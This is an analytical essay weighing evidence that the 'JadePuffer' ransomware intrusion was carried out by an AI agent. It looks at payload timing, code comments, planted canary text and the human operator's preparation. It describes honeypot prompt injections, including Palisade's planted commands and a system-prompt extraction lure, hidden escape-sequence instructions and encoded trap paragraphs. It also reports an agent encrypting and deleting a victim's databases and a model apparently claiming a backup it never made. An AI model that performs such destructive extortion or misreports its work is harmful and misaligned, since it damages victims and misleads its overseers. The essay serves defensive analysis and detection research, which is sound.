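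A bigger problem with treating this series as accurate diagnosis is that the final script tries to copy the program from the container, where the attacker had looked after the failed download and found it missing. Clark doesn't explain how it could have got there in the meantime. When Sysdig's researchers fetched the program from the attacker's server, its name began with a dot, and the name without the dot returned a "not found" error. The attacker had asked for the name without the dot. If the server was the same on the day of the attack, the attacker only needed to add the dot, but instead spent five minutes building an elaborate way to copy a missing file. Clark calls the change of plan "an agentic tell", but either an agent or a person might make this mistake.

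The longest gap, 144 seconds, fell between the sixth version, which included a trial run that only scanned the files, and the seventh, which was ready to encrypt them. The trial may have taken that long, but a cautious criminal would also want to check its results before letting an agent continue, and the timestamps fit either explanation.

### Could a person have kept up?

On the podcast with Clark, Morin said that a person could not work out a problem in 31 seconds, "never mind" type 15 lines of code. Clark's report makes much the same argument. Neither cites measurements of how fast people work.

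A person could not have written the repair by hand in 31 seconds unless they had the code ready. The part that Clark prints is about 500 characters long, so they would have had to type more than 190 words a minute without stopping to think. A good typist manages perhaps 80. Reusing parts of the first payload would save some typing, but probably not enough.

People can solve some problems in 31 seconds, despite the claim that they can't. Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2021), in *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training*, recorded 4,439 commands from 50 people who were practising attacks on a simulated network. The trainees' median gaps between commands averaged 15 seconds. The average gap was 73 seconds because the trainees sometimes stopped for a long time. One of them mistyped a command and corrected it seven seconds later.

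Savin, Asseri and colleagues (2023), in *Battle Ground*, recorded ten people playing a one-hour hacking game. Together the players entered 2,994 commands, about one every 12 seconds per player. In a short extract of the keystrokes, one player changes a connection setting and tries again several times, with gaps of 0 to 25 seconds.

JadePuffer's gaps of 12, 12, 19 and 11 seconds would not stand out in either group. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) treats gaps of more than ten seconds as more typical of a human, so all four would look slow for an agent by that standard. That standard suits short commands better than whole programs, which take a model longer to write.

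JadePuffer's attacker sent a new program after each gap. By contrast, many of the trainees' commands were only a few letters long, and their shortest gaps came when they pasted a command or repeated the last one.

The gaps are also surprisingly even. A person who had just tested a login could repeat the test in a few seconds, but should need much longer to find out why it failed. The attacker took 11 or 12 seconds on the tests and only 19 on the repair. We would expect this if a model spent most of the time writing out the next payload, whether the step was easy or hard. Four gaps are too few to prove it, and Clark picked this sequence out of hundreds of payloads because it was striking.

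So a model almost certainly wrote the repair, but that doesn't settle whether a person was carrying messages to and from it. The table below uses assumed times, in seconds, to illustrate how long one round of pasting a result into a chatbot and sending back the code might take.

| Step | In a great hurry | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Read the result | 2 | 10 |
| Paste it into the chatbot | 3 | 6 |
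| Wait for the code | 5 | 15 |
| Check the code | 0 | 15 |
| Paste the code back and send it | 3 | 6 |
| Wait for the target's reply | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **54** |

There were two rounds between the failed login and the repair. On these figures, they would take the hurried person 28 seconds and the unhurried one 108. Sysdig recorded 31 seconds, so a person could just about have done it by pasting, but only without checking any of the code. They could have saved some time by asking the chatbot for several payloads at once. It seems unlikely that anyone would keep this up for hundreds of payloads when free software can do the copying, but the 31 seconds alone don't rule it out.

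The gaps of 11 to 19 seconds are no evidence against a person approving an agent's commands. Someone could read a short summary of the next step in about five seconds and press a key in about one more. A person could also have watched the whole attack and stepped in only when they disagreed, which would leave no trace in the timing until they did.

### Do agents pause?

Sysdig treats it as a general rule that a human in the loop leaves breaks in the timeline, whereas "An ATA doesn't pause," as Morin says of agentic threat actors. The rule is unreliable because agents sometimes pause and human involvement doesn't always cause breaks.

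In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues measured the timing of six AI agents that browse the web, giving each agent the same tasks on the same website 30 times. The ChatGPT agent worked in short bursts with long pauses between them, and seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds, far longer than the others. Kang and colleagues think it was probably waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length. The Claude agent was fast and regular, and the Gemini agent was slow but evenly paced.

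They conclude that timing depends largely on the agent system's design and may change with the task or website. An attacking agent does different work from a browsing agent, but it also has to wait for its model and tools. One of Sysdig's cases may not follow the rule either. Morin writes that the attack of 10 May took under an hour, with "no hesitation between steps", but the timestamps in Clark's report on that attack show a gap of just over an hour.

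A pause is therefore poor evidence of a person. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, were sceptical of timing evidence in general. One pointed out that attackers have long randomised their timing to avoid detection, and another expected a rogue AI to keep human hours. A third thought that an agent working through a long task step by step might look human without trying. The study rates timing as the least reliable of its three kinds of behavioural evidence, but it draws on only three interviews on this question and no experiments. There is no sign that JadePuffer's attacker tried to disguise the timing, so the first two experts' concerns matter more for future attacks than for this one.

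A complete list of times would be much more useful than a few examples. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked for human influence on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by measuring the gaps between each account's posts. It classed accounts with irregular gaps as influenced by people. A 44-hour shutdown of the site tested this method, because people had to log some of the agents back in. Irregular accounts made up 37 per cent of the total but 88 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart. This suggests that timing can reveal something about human involvement, given enough data and a way to check the answer.

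The same measure isn't useful for the few timestamps Sysdig has published. It divides the standard deviation of the gaps by their average, so a higher number means a less regular series. The login sequence scores about 0.24 and the July scripts about 0.78. This would make the attacker look machine-like in June and much less so in July, although Sysdig considers both attacks agentic. The two series are not really comparable, because the July gaps are between versions of a script and the attacker may have run other commands in between.

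Sysdig could learn more from the timing of all 600 payloads. If an agent was working alone, the gaps between them should depend mostly on how much code the model had to write and how long the previous payload took to run. If a person was reviewing the work, there should be extra delays before risky or irreversible steps, such as encrypting the settings or deleting a database. Clark reports no such comparison. Even if Sysdig found no extra delays, a person could have been approving every step without reading it.

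## How the attacker reacted to planted text

An LLM can correct a failed payload only if it reads what the payload returned, and Clark's third line of evidence is about this reading. If an attacker uses text that defenders left on a machine, and that text is useful only to a reader who understands it, then someone or something on the attacker's side has understood it.

### What Sysdig has disclosed

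Clark describes this evidence in two sentences of the July report. Clark writes that the attacker responded to free text on the target with an action that made sense only if someone or something had understood the text, and that the same behaviour recurred in sessions weeks apart. Clark doesn't say what the text or the action was, or how often this happened.

Sysdig's later written accounts describe no new instance of the attacker reacting to planted text, although the attacker had returned to the same server by the time of the 20 July follow-up. In that follow-up, Clark lists the attacker's understanding of planted text as one of the signs of autonomy. Morin retold the attack a day later without mentioning planted text.

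In the August podcast, Clark explained that Sysdig hides instructions and the locations of resources in encoded paragraphs, sometimes written in rare languages. If the attacker goes to the location, Sysdig sees the visit. A script that searches for fixed patterns, such as web addresses, has nothing to extract because the paragraph consists of ordinary sentences. The JadePuffer attacker probably encountered a paragraph like this, but we can't be sure because Clark was partly describing Sysdig's general practice.

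Sysdig has a good reason to keep the planted text secret, since attackers could filter out any text it published. But outsiders therefore can't check this evidence as they can some of the comments and timestamps. They have only Clark's word that the attacker's action had no other explanation.

CyberScoop dates the attack to late June and Clark's report came out on 1 July, so if the sessions were "weeks apart", at least one probably took place by mid-June. Clark doesn't say anything else about the earlier sessions or explain how Sysdig linked them. If the same attacker was behind them, the reaction is less likely to be a fluke, because it happened more than once. But a person would also have had weeks to study what the first session turned up.

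### The intrusion of 29 May 2026

Sysdig gave more detail about the planted text in an earlier case. On 29 May 2026, an attacker broke into a server running marimo, the notebook program also involved in the 10 May attack. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker escaped from the program's container to the machine running it and copied password hashes and login keys. The attacker also used a stolen token to read the secrets of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers together.

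Clark's evidence for the 10 May attack came entirely from the attacker's own commands. This time, Sysdig had also planted text in two places.

The first planted text was an error message in JSON. Such messages often include a reference that helps support staff find the fault in their logs. Sysdig added a canary that pointed to an endpoint, a server address where programs send requests, and the attacker sent a request to it. Clark argues that a person would skip over such text and only a client that treats the whole reply as authoritative would act on it.

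That underestimates people. Intruders have good reason to read error messages closely, since these can reveal how a system works, and an unfamiliar endpoint is an obvious thing to try. A scanner might also have found it, because some scanners request anything that looks like an address. Clark doesn't show how the message referred to the endpoint. If it gave the address in plain form, the visit is weak evidence of an LLM. The encoded paragraphs Clark described in August are much better in this respect.

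The second piece of text was an instruction hidden with escape sequences, short codes that make a terminal change the colour of text, move the cursor or hide what follows. Sysdig put it into the output of the attacker's commands. A person at an ordinary terminal would not have seen it, but the attacker's tools sent it back. Clark infers that a tool was reading the raw stream of characters, which seems right. But a script that repeats or logs what it receives could also return the text without interpreting it. Clark reports that the tools echoed the instruction but doesn't claim that the attacker obeyed it.

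Clark's remaining evidence in this case is about the commands. The attacker labelled each block of output, much as the attacker of 10 May had used lines of dashes. The attacker also tested the delivery method before sending real code, first with the word "hello" and then with "hello" and "world" in separate pieces. Clark considers this the behaviour of an autonomous harness, but careful programmers run the same kind of test. Taken together, all these signs mean that an LLM was probably involved, but Clark's claim that they "establish" an agent-driven attack is too strong.

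### What different readers would do

An invented example shows why an encoded paragraph is a better test. Suppose a defender leaves a file of notes on a server, with one paragraph written in Faroese and encoded in Base64. The paragraph says that the spare database keys are in the folder named after the capital of Iceland. The word "Reykjavik" appears nowhere in the file, and no legitimate user needs that folder. The server records every attempt to open it.

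A scanner would copy the file or search it for passwords and addresses. It might decode the Base64, but it still wouldn't find the name of the folder. It could guess the name by trying every word in a long list, but then the defender would also see thousands of wrong guesses.

A person would see a block of meaningless letters. They might recognise the encoding, decode the text, run it through a translation program and work out the answer, but this would take a minute or more. Most intruders would probably not bother, though some might think an encoded paragraph contained a secret.

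An agent would receive the paragraph along with the rest of the file. A capable model can decode a short passage of Base64, translate it and name the capital of Iceland without tools, so it could request the folder in its next command.

A person using a chatbot could just as easily leave the same request in the server's records as an agent would. They would paste the file's contents into the chatbot, which would suggest looking in the folder, and then they would send the command themselves.

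The table applies the same reasoning to the planted texts that Clark describes.

| What the attacker did | Script | Person alone | Person with a chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited an endpoint mentioned in an error message | Possible, if it collects addresses | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Sent back an invisible instruction | Possible, if it repeats its input | Unlikely | Possible, if the hidden text gets copied too | Possible |
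| Visited a location described in an encoded paragraph | Very unlikely | Possible, but slow | Possible | Possible |

Whether hidden text gets copied depends on how the defender hid it. Someone who selects and copies a whole passage usually also copies any text hidden only by matching its background colour.

An attacker could also use a hybrid that Clark doesn't consider, in which a fixed script sends every stolen file to an LLM, prompts it to list any passwords or locations, and tries whatever it lists. The LLM would interpret the planted text but wouldn't choose any of the steps. A reaction to planted text therefore can't rule out such a script, though JadePuffer's improvised repairs make it unlikely that the attacker relied on one throughout.

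### Palisade's honeypot

Clark acknowledged on the podcast that Sysdig did not invent this method. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) traces it to late 2024, when two teams independently put prompt injections into honeypots. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow instructions from someone other than its user. One team built Mantis, which used such text to sabotage attacking agents. Its builders claimed that it was more than 95 per cent effective, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

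The other team, Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of the AI safety group Palisade Research, wanted to know whether any agents were attacking real servers. They adapted Cowrie, a honeypot that imitates a server with SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine's command line. *LLM Agent Honeypot* describes how they planted instructions in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in files.

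One welcome message told the LLM to enter the meaningless command "cat8193" before continuing with its task. Another text said the command needed a key, which was the name of the first US president. An attacker who entered the right name was then asked to write a poem about their original purpose on the server. The poem was meant to get an agent to disclose its instructions.

Reworr and Volkov had first tried different wordings on hacking agents built with GPT-4o. Presenting a new instruction as an important message worked better than telling an agent to ignore its previous instructions. The agents also revealed their system prompts less readily than they took on an extra task, so the honeypot showed the request for the prompt only after an attacker had obeyed a simpler instruction.

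The planted instructions were meant to separate LLMs from ordinary bots. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* gives the example of asking what sound cats make, which a simple bot can't answer. A person could answer it and pretend to be an LLM, so Reworr and Volkov then checked response times. Their own agents had typically replied within 1.7 seconds, which is too fast for a person to read the text and type an answer. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so timing alone could not have identified agents.

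In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents. In one session, the attacker followed a planted instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal a system prompt. In another, the attacker also complied but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this second attacker was probably a person.

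By December 2025, the project's dashboard, also called *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents. Only three of the 14 had also passed the timing test. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

The other 11 could have been people playing along, people using chatbots, or agents slower than the ones Reworr and Volkov had tested. The last possibility has become more plausible since 2024, because many newer models reason at length before they answer. JadePuffer's attacker took 11 to 19 seconds between payloads in the login sequence. At that pace, Palisade's dashboard would have listed the attacker as a possible agent but not a confirmed one.

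Sysdig dealt with human readers differently, by encoding its paragraphs so that people would find them slow and tedious to understand. Response time would still be useful evidence, because a person without an LLM could hardly have gone to the hidden location within a few seconds of displaying the paragraph. Clark hasn't published the attacker's response time.

### False alarms

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from prompt injection, shows why canaries appeal to defenders. It proposes giving an agent decoy tools that no legitimate task requires, so that any use of one confirms an attack "with one hundred percent precision". That is enough to establish that an attack has happened, but Sysdig also needs to know what kind of attacker used the canary. A canary identifies an LLM with certainty only if nobody else could have followed it.

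An instruction that only an LLM would follow may still be followed by an LLM other than the intended one. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a personal website whose pages carried one of three instructions in tiny white text for 11 days in April 2026. Each instruction told visiting agents to request a certain address and include a code and their own name. A request with only the code counted as partial confirmation, which is sensible because a simple program could copy the code from the page but would have to get the name from somewhere else. The site logged 59 requests, 11 of which were tests.

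Those visitors were on an ordinary website, and there is no reason to think they were attackers. Search tools and research assistants could easily set off the same trap. This isn't a concern for JadePuffer, because the attacker had already broken into the server.

A better-known honeypot study has a different problem. Candela, a security researcher, put fake credentials and hidden instructions into the pages of a web honeypot. Within hours, it received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit node of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses by routing their traffic through several relays. Candela attributed the requests to an LLM agent because the visitor switched between tools, found the fake credentials in the page's code comments, sent requests in bursts and changed strategy partway through.

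None of these signs shows the visitor obeying a planted instruction, which would have been better evidence. Scripts and people also look for passwords in a page's code. The requests averaged one every 20 seconds, a pace a person could manage. Many people share each Tor exit node, so the changes of tool and strategy might have come from more than one visitor. An agent is a reasonable guess, but the study is weak support for using planted instructions to detect agents.

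False alarms matter most when agents are rare. Palisade initially found about one possible agent per million interactions. At that rate, a test that wrongly flagged one interaction in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms for every real agent. The proportion of agents has probably risen a lot since then. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a November report from the cloud security firm Wiz, describes "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks". An analyst in 2026 therefore needs less evidence than one in 2024 did to conclude that an attacker is an agent.

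Sysdig could measure its rate of false alarms, because it runs many honeypots and most of their visitors are presumably simple bots. Clark's argument against a script would be very strong if thousands of those bots had displayed the planted paragraphs and none had gone to the hidden locations, but Clark has not published such a count.

### Models that ignore planted text

A test of this kind can also miss agents. Pasquini and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions. In a month-long public competition, experts tried to make agents based on 22 leading models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports more than 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3 per cent. The organisers used this data to build a benchmark, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time. Most injections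 therefore fail, but a carefully chosen one may work on almost any of these agents.

Getting an agent to break a rule is presumably harder than getting it to open a folder, so these figures may understate how well a honeypot's instructions work. Still, a defender who sees no reaction can't conclude that there was no agent. The harness might have cut off the output before the planted text. JadePuffer's attacker, for example, printed only the first 3,000 characters of a stolen file.

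Sysdig's method is less vulnerable to this kind of training. Clark was reluctant to call it prompt injection, with good reason. An injected instruction works only if the model follows instructions from an untrusted source, whereas a hint about where to find database keys helps the agent with the task it already has. An attacking agent that ignored everything it found on its target would be useless. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* also describes 15 techniques for luring, exposing and trapping agents, most of which don't depend on prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues use traps without injection to identify an attacker's model and harness.

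Laboratory tests confirm that attacking agents attend closely to what they find. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 test attacks by seven models on an Amazon cloud account built for the purpose. In one test, Tracebit planted a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. Four of the models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, and in 2 of 40 with it. Some of the agents believed the report and stopped early.

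Another of Tracebit's traps used layers of encryption. The model GLM spent time trying to crack them, so it took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of 4. This suggests that a model may spend time working out text that it can't immediately read, as it would have to with Sysdig's paragraphs.

Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in these results. It didn't test people, who might also have believed the fake report. It found more capable models harder to deceive. When Tracebit combined all nine of its techniques, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs.

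Attackers can also warn their agents about traps. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which Rouxii, an AI tool for simulated break-ins, correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19 per cent when it didn't. JadePuffer's attacker evidently gave no such warning, or the warning didn't work.

### Reading the text and making the decisions

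If Clark's description is accurate, the reaction to the planted text is strong evidence that an LLM was reading the output of the attacker's commands. It is also strong evidence against a simple script, but weaker evidence against a person working without an LLM, because a patient person could have decoded the paragraph. The reaction fits an AI-assisted attack almost as well as an agent-driven one.

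The evidence may also cover only part of the attack. Sysdig had planted its text on the Langflow server, which the attacker searched in the first half, and Clark doesn't say when the attacker reacted to it. If an LLM was reading files on that server, it may well have gone on to read the replies from the second server, but the planted text can't confirm this or show who decided to encrypt the second server's settings and delete its databases.

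The attacker's reaction slightly favours an agent working with little oversight. A person who asked why the LLM suggested visiting such an odd location would have learned that the idea came from an encoded paragraph, perhaps in a rare language, and might well have suspected a trap. The attacker visited it anyway, and did something similar in another session weeks apart. But plenty of people accept a chatbot's suggestions without asking where they came from, so a person could have reacted the same way.

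## Traces of a human's part

The attacker's comments, timing and reaction to planted text help to show who composed the steps of the attack, but they are much weaker evidence of who started it. "A human still set up and pointed the operation", Clark told CyberScoop, adding that this person also chose the victim and provided a command-and-control server, from which an attacker directs a break-in, and a staging server for stolen data.

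### What the person prepared

Sysdig can't see the attacker's prompt or settings, so Clark must have inferred most of this from the activity recorded on the target's side and from how such attacks usually work. Some of it is better supported than the rest.

The command-and-control server certainly existed. Clark lists a single internet address as the source of the June break-in and what followed, and the task the attacker scheduled on the Langflow server contacted the same address. Somebody must have rented that machine or taken it over.

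The staging server is more doubtful, because its address appears only in the code comment about the unverified backup. The address belongs to a hosting company, but a model could easily have made up an address that happened to belong to one. In that case, nobody provided a staging server.

The best evidence of preparation is the root password for the victim's database. Clark's report says the password's origin is unknown, but CyberScoop concludes that a person got it through an earlier compromise. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, states this as fact. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that a human found the credentials for the initial break-in. This presumably refers to the root password, since the flaw in Langflow let the attacker in without credentials.

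The password may have come from an earlier compromise, but there are other possibilities. The database was open to the internet, so a program might have guessed the password. The operator might also have bought it from another criminal, or an agent could have found it in a session that Sysdig didn't record. The attacker seems to have brought the password from somewhere else, and probably the victim's address too. If the Langflow server was a honeypot, it is hard to see why anything on it would have pointed to a real company's database.

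This supports Clark's statement that a person chose the victim, though the choice may have been indirect. The person could have told a program to collect every exposed database with a weak password, and so selected this one without having heard of the company.

### The dispute over "no human"

Much of the coverage left this person out. On 3 July, Paganini (2026) wrote on the news site Security Affairs that an AI agent had encrypted data "without humans". Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reported that there was "no human at the keyboard". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents describes the agent encrypting or deleting the victim's records "without human intervention". *The AI Ransomware That Couldn't Get Paid* (2026), an opinion piece in Insurance Journal, goes furthest, describing an attack that ran "without a single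 human directing it".

These phrases don't all mean the same thing. "No human at the keyboard" is close to Clark's own claim, and it would still be true if a person had launched the agent and then left it to run alone. "Without a single human directing it" suggests that nobody gave the agent a goal, which Clark has not claimed.

Sysdig's report made the misunderstanding easy. Clark writes there that the failed login was repaired "without human intervention", which a record from the target's side can't establish. The report barely covers the operator's preparations, which Clark later listed for reporters. Clark also introduces JadePuffer as the operator's name but then refers to "JADEPUFFER's system prompt", as if it were the software's name.

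Aaron Walton, who works on threat intelligence at the security firm Expel, complains mainly about that confusion. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes him as saying that second-hand reports "lose sight of the operator". He worries that people will blame the AI instead of the criminals using it, and will fear attacks in which the AI chooses its own targets.

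Walton also says that a human directed the LLM. Clark agrees, if this means that a human gave it a target and a goal. But Walton offers no evidence that a human guided the individual steps. Walton's examples, a lost encryption key and a missing Bitcoin address, are about how well the operator had prepared.

According to Silicon Canals, the technology news site TechCrunch also reported that calling the attack fully autonomous overstated what had happened, because a human had chosen the target, set up the servers and supplied credentials. Silicon Canals also objects to Clark's claim that the skill needed to run ransomware had dropped to the cost of running an agent. It argues that if someone still has to find each victim and obtain a password, that work limits how many attacks one person can run.

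The objection is fair for JadePuffer, but it is unclear how much work people did. Programs can find thousands of exposed databases and test passwords on them, and one command-and-control server can support many attacks.

Sysdig later worded its claim more carefully. In the 20 July follow-up, Clark wrote that the first attack had shown that "a human can point an agent at an environment" and that an LLM can then carry out the extortion. This clarifies the original claim without withdrawing it, as does Clark's remark on the August podcast about the human behind every attack.

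### The ransom note and its Bitcoin address

The ransom note consisted of a message, a Bitcoin address and an email address at Proton, a provider known for privacy. The version that Clark prints doesn't state a price. In it, the attacker claims to have encrypted customer data and personal information as well as the Nacos settings, but the payload that created the note encrypted only the settings. The attacker started deleting the customer databases afterwards.

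Clark found no match for the email address in threat intelligence databases or abuse reports, and the name of the database table that held the note didn't match any known series of MySQL attacks. A new criminal might have chosen both, or a model might have made them up. The Bitcoin address could also have come from a person or a model, but there is more evidence about it.

The address is the standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation of a "Pay-to-Script-Hash" address, a type that sets conditions for spending a payment. It is also in use, with 737 confirmed transactions and about 46 bitcoins received in total, by Clark's count. Its balance is zero because somebody has moved every deposit out immediately.

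Clark says the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to an unconnected person who collects whatever arrives. Or the operator may have given the agent the address of a wallet they controlled, which "happens to coincide" with the example. Clark says Sysdig can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

An address of this type represents a 160-bit number, which the wallet software computes by hashing the spending conditions. There are about 1.5 × 10^48 such numbers, so the chance that a new wallet would match the example address is effectively zero. The match therefore can't be a coincidence in the ordinary sense, as ITPro reported it might be. If the operator controls the wallet, they must be its long-standing owner or have obtained the means to spend from it, which is possible, but few people can be in that position.

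A model that needed a Bitcoin address but was not given one could reproduce an example that had appeared many times in its training data. It would be very unlikely to invent a valid address, because Bitcoin addresses contain check characters that catch typing mistakes, and a made-up address would pass the check only about once in four billion tries.

The wallet's history doesn't help much. A program that empties the wallet automatically would leave the same pattern whoever owned it. Clark gives no dates for the deposits, so we can't tell whether the wallet became busier after the attack, though anyone can look this up because Bitcoin transactions are public. Nobody has connected any deposit to a JadePuffer victim.

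The operator may also have supplied the address without controlling the wallet, a possibility Clark doesn't mention. A beginner might have copied it from a tutorial or left it in a template. *Insurance Journal* suggests instead that the attack was a rehearsal and that the operator deliberately chose a convincing placeholder to avoid exposing a real wallet. The article calls the address "permanently empty", which is misleading because the wallet has received 46 bitcoins.

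I think the model most likely supplied the payment address from memory. If so, a person who read the payload before sending it should have noticed that the ransom would go to a stranger. Two minutes later the attacker replaced the note to add the number of encrypted settings, and Clark doesn't report any change to the address. So it seems likely that nobody who wanted the money read the note carefully. This is evidence against an AI-assisted attack in which a person studied each step. But a person may still have approved the payloads without reading them, or the attack may have been a script that an LLM wrote earlier and nobody checked.

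### The lost key

Walton considers the handling of the encryption key a sign of an amateur, because the operator let the LLM encrypt a system without making sure the key would survive. Clark's report also treats the key as lost, since the payload only printed it.

But the printed key may well have reached the attacker. Sysdig's case for an agent depends on the attacker reading what the payloads printed, such as the results of a login, and the key would have come back with that output. Many harnesses log everything the model reads, so the operator could have found the key there later. A person using a chatbot would have seen the key on the screen and could have copied it into a file. Sysdig would have recorded the same payload in either case.

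Printing the key was a fairly sensible way to get it. An attacker wouldn't want to store the key on the victim's server, and wouldn't need to send it separately if the output was coming back anyway.

The key may still have been lost if the harness kept no log or the operator never checked it. But the payload alone doesn't show that nobody had the key, let alone that "the key never existed", as *Insurance Journal* puts it. The key also wouldn't have helped recover the databases that the attacker deleted.

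### Model errors or an unskilled operator?

The claim about AES-256 looks like an honest mistake. The payload generated a random 32-byte key, the right length for AES-256. MySQL's function accepts it but reduces it to 128 bits by default. Whoever wrote the payload probably intended AES-256 and didn't know about the default. Either a model or a competent programmer who rarely encrypts anything in MySQL could make this mistake.

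The backup claim is more revealing because it appeared in a code comment. The attacker had no reason to expect the victim to read the comment, so it was probably not a bluff to convince the victim that the attacker held a copy of the data. A person is also unlikely to write a note to themselves about a backup they never made. A plausible explanation is that a model wrote the claim, since models sometimes describe work as finished when it isn't.

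There are two other possible explanations for the comment. The operator could have told the agent that a backup existed, or the backup might have been real, if the attacker had copied the data directly from another machine, out of Sysdig's sight. An operator's lack of skill explains the comment least well, though a more careful operator would have checked for a backup before allowing the deletion.

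*Insurance Journal* argues that carelessness can't explain these failures, because an attacker careless enough to neglect the payment should also have been careless in the break-in. It suggests instead that the attack was a rehearsal, and compares it with NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 disguised as ransomware but could not restore the victims' files.

The argument works only if the same person or model did both the technical work and the extortion. An LLM could have been good at MySQL while its operator was bad at extortion. A model can write a login repair from general knowledge, but it needs somebody to give it the operator's wallet address. We would expect competent technical work and a useless payment address from a capable agent with a careless operator, but we might also get them from a careless person using a chatbot.

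### ENCFORGE and the reused email address

When the attacker returned in July, the signs of preparation were clearer. Instead of using MySQL's own encryption, the attacker tried to install ENCFORGE, a program already compiled into machine code. According to Clark, it looks for about 180 file types, including many that hold AI models and training data. The copy Sysdig found was for Linux but also contained code for disabling recovery on Windows.

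ENCFORGE avoids the problem of the lost key. It encrypts the victim's files with a new key, then encrypts that key with a public key stored in the program. Only someone with the matching private key can recover it, so the attacker doesn't need to save anything during the attack. An error message in ENCFORGE also refers to a companion program for generating keys. Someone evidently planned to charge victims for restoring their files, or at least wanted to be able to.

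This is good evidence that someone equipped the agent in advance, but not that a person wrote the program by hand. Clark said on the podcast that it is hard to tell whether AI built a program like this, but that the attacker probably used AI. In the follow-up, Clark wrote that the attacker had matured "in only a matter of days", which assumes the operator made ENCFORGE after the June attack. The operator might already have had it or got it from somebody else.

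The attacker's final script also gave ENCFORGE two campaign labels, "gcp_test" for a trial run and "gcp_h1" for the real one. GCP usually stands for Google Cloud Platform. Clark infers that the operator was tracking this machine as one target in a larger campaign. That is possible, but Sysdig says an agent was writing the script at the time, and a model could easily have made up the labels to fill in a required setting. Earlier in July, Clark had told CyberScoop that Sysdig had not seen operations against other victims.

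#### Was it the same operator?

ENCFORGE's ransom note gives the same Proton email address as the June note. Clark calls this the strongest link between the two attacks. But Sysdig had already published the address in its first report, so anyone could have copied it.

A copycat would normally gain nothing by reusing the email address, because victims would write to somebody else. But if a model had invented the address in June and nobody owned it, a reader of Sysdig's report could have registered it. This is far-fetched, but it means the email address alone can't settle the matter.

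The internet address is a better link. The July attack came from the same source address as the June one, and Clark said on the podcast that this had made the connection easy. Sysdig had published that address too, but to use it, a copycat would need control of the machine, or access to it if it was a shared service. The attacker also returned to the same Langflow server, whose address Sysdig had not published. Together, these links make it very likely that the same operator was behind both attacks.

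Morin gave a different reason on the podcast, saying that the two ransom notes listed the same cryptocurrency wallet. The ENCFORGE note in Clark's follow-up doesn't list a wallet, so Morin probably meant the email address.

#### A real person behind the address

The reuse of the email address suggests that it belongs to the operator, who probably opened the mailbox and gave the agent the address before the June attack. A made-up address could have stayed in the attacker's files from June to July, and a model could have copied it into ENCFORGE. But the operator would then have twice overlooked that victims could not reach them, the second time in a program designed to make the files recoverable.

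The July note also suggests why the Bitcoin address in the June note was wrong. In July, victims were supposed to write to the mailbox, and the attacker would reply with payment instructions. If the operator had the same plan in June, they might have given the agent an email address but no wallet. The model would then have included a Bitcoin address because ransom notes usually have one, and used the example it had memorised. This is speculative, but it would explain why the June note had a real email address and a useless Bitcoin address.

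### Which model, and with what instructions?

CyberScoop reports that the attack involved several models and immediately afterward lists the AI services whose keys the agent had accessed. According to Silicon Canals, Clark told TechCrunch that the agent had stolen those keys and that they were not evidence of what powered it. Silicon Canals also reports that Sysdig couldn't identify the model.

The statement in CyberScoop therefore probably comes from a misunderstanding about the stolen keys. The attack could still have involved more than one model, such as one to plan and another to write code, but Clark's written accounts give no evidence of this.

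Silicon Canals also reports that Geoff McDonald, a Microsoft researcher, thinks the operator probably used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, after removing its safety training. McDonald bases this on tests in which the safeguards on leading commercial models held up. Those tests make the theory plausible, but attackers do get help from commercial models, as the FortiGate attacker did.

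The identity of the model determines who else might have records. A commercial provider might have kept the prompts and replies, which could show what the operator asked for and when. If the model ran on the operator's own machine, there may be no such record outside the operator's control. No AI company appears to have said publicly that it found JadePuffer in its logs.

### Who has confirmed the attack?

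Almost everything public about JadePuffer comes from Sysdig. The security firm WatchGuard acknowledges this in its entry on the attack, *Ransomware*, but still repeats that the agent acted "without human intervention". Expel and the news sites comment on Sysdig's findings or report what Clark told them. No outside investigator seems to have published an analysis of the payloads, and the victim remains anonymous.

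Sysdig sells software for detecting attacks, so it benefits when companies worry about AI agents. In November 2026, it launched AI Defense, a product it advertises as a way to "see, stop, and prove what agents do". Silicon Canals points out that security vendors gain from the stronger version of the JadePuffer story, while AI companies gain from a weaker one. Expel, where Walton works, also sells security services.

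This is a reason to want independent evidence, but there is no sign that Sysdig invented or hid anything. Clark published several facts that complicate the claim, which a firm interested only in publicity could have left out. They include the unexplained password, the innocent explanation for the Bitcoin address and the lack of evidence for a backup.

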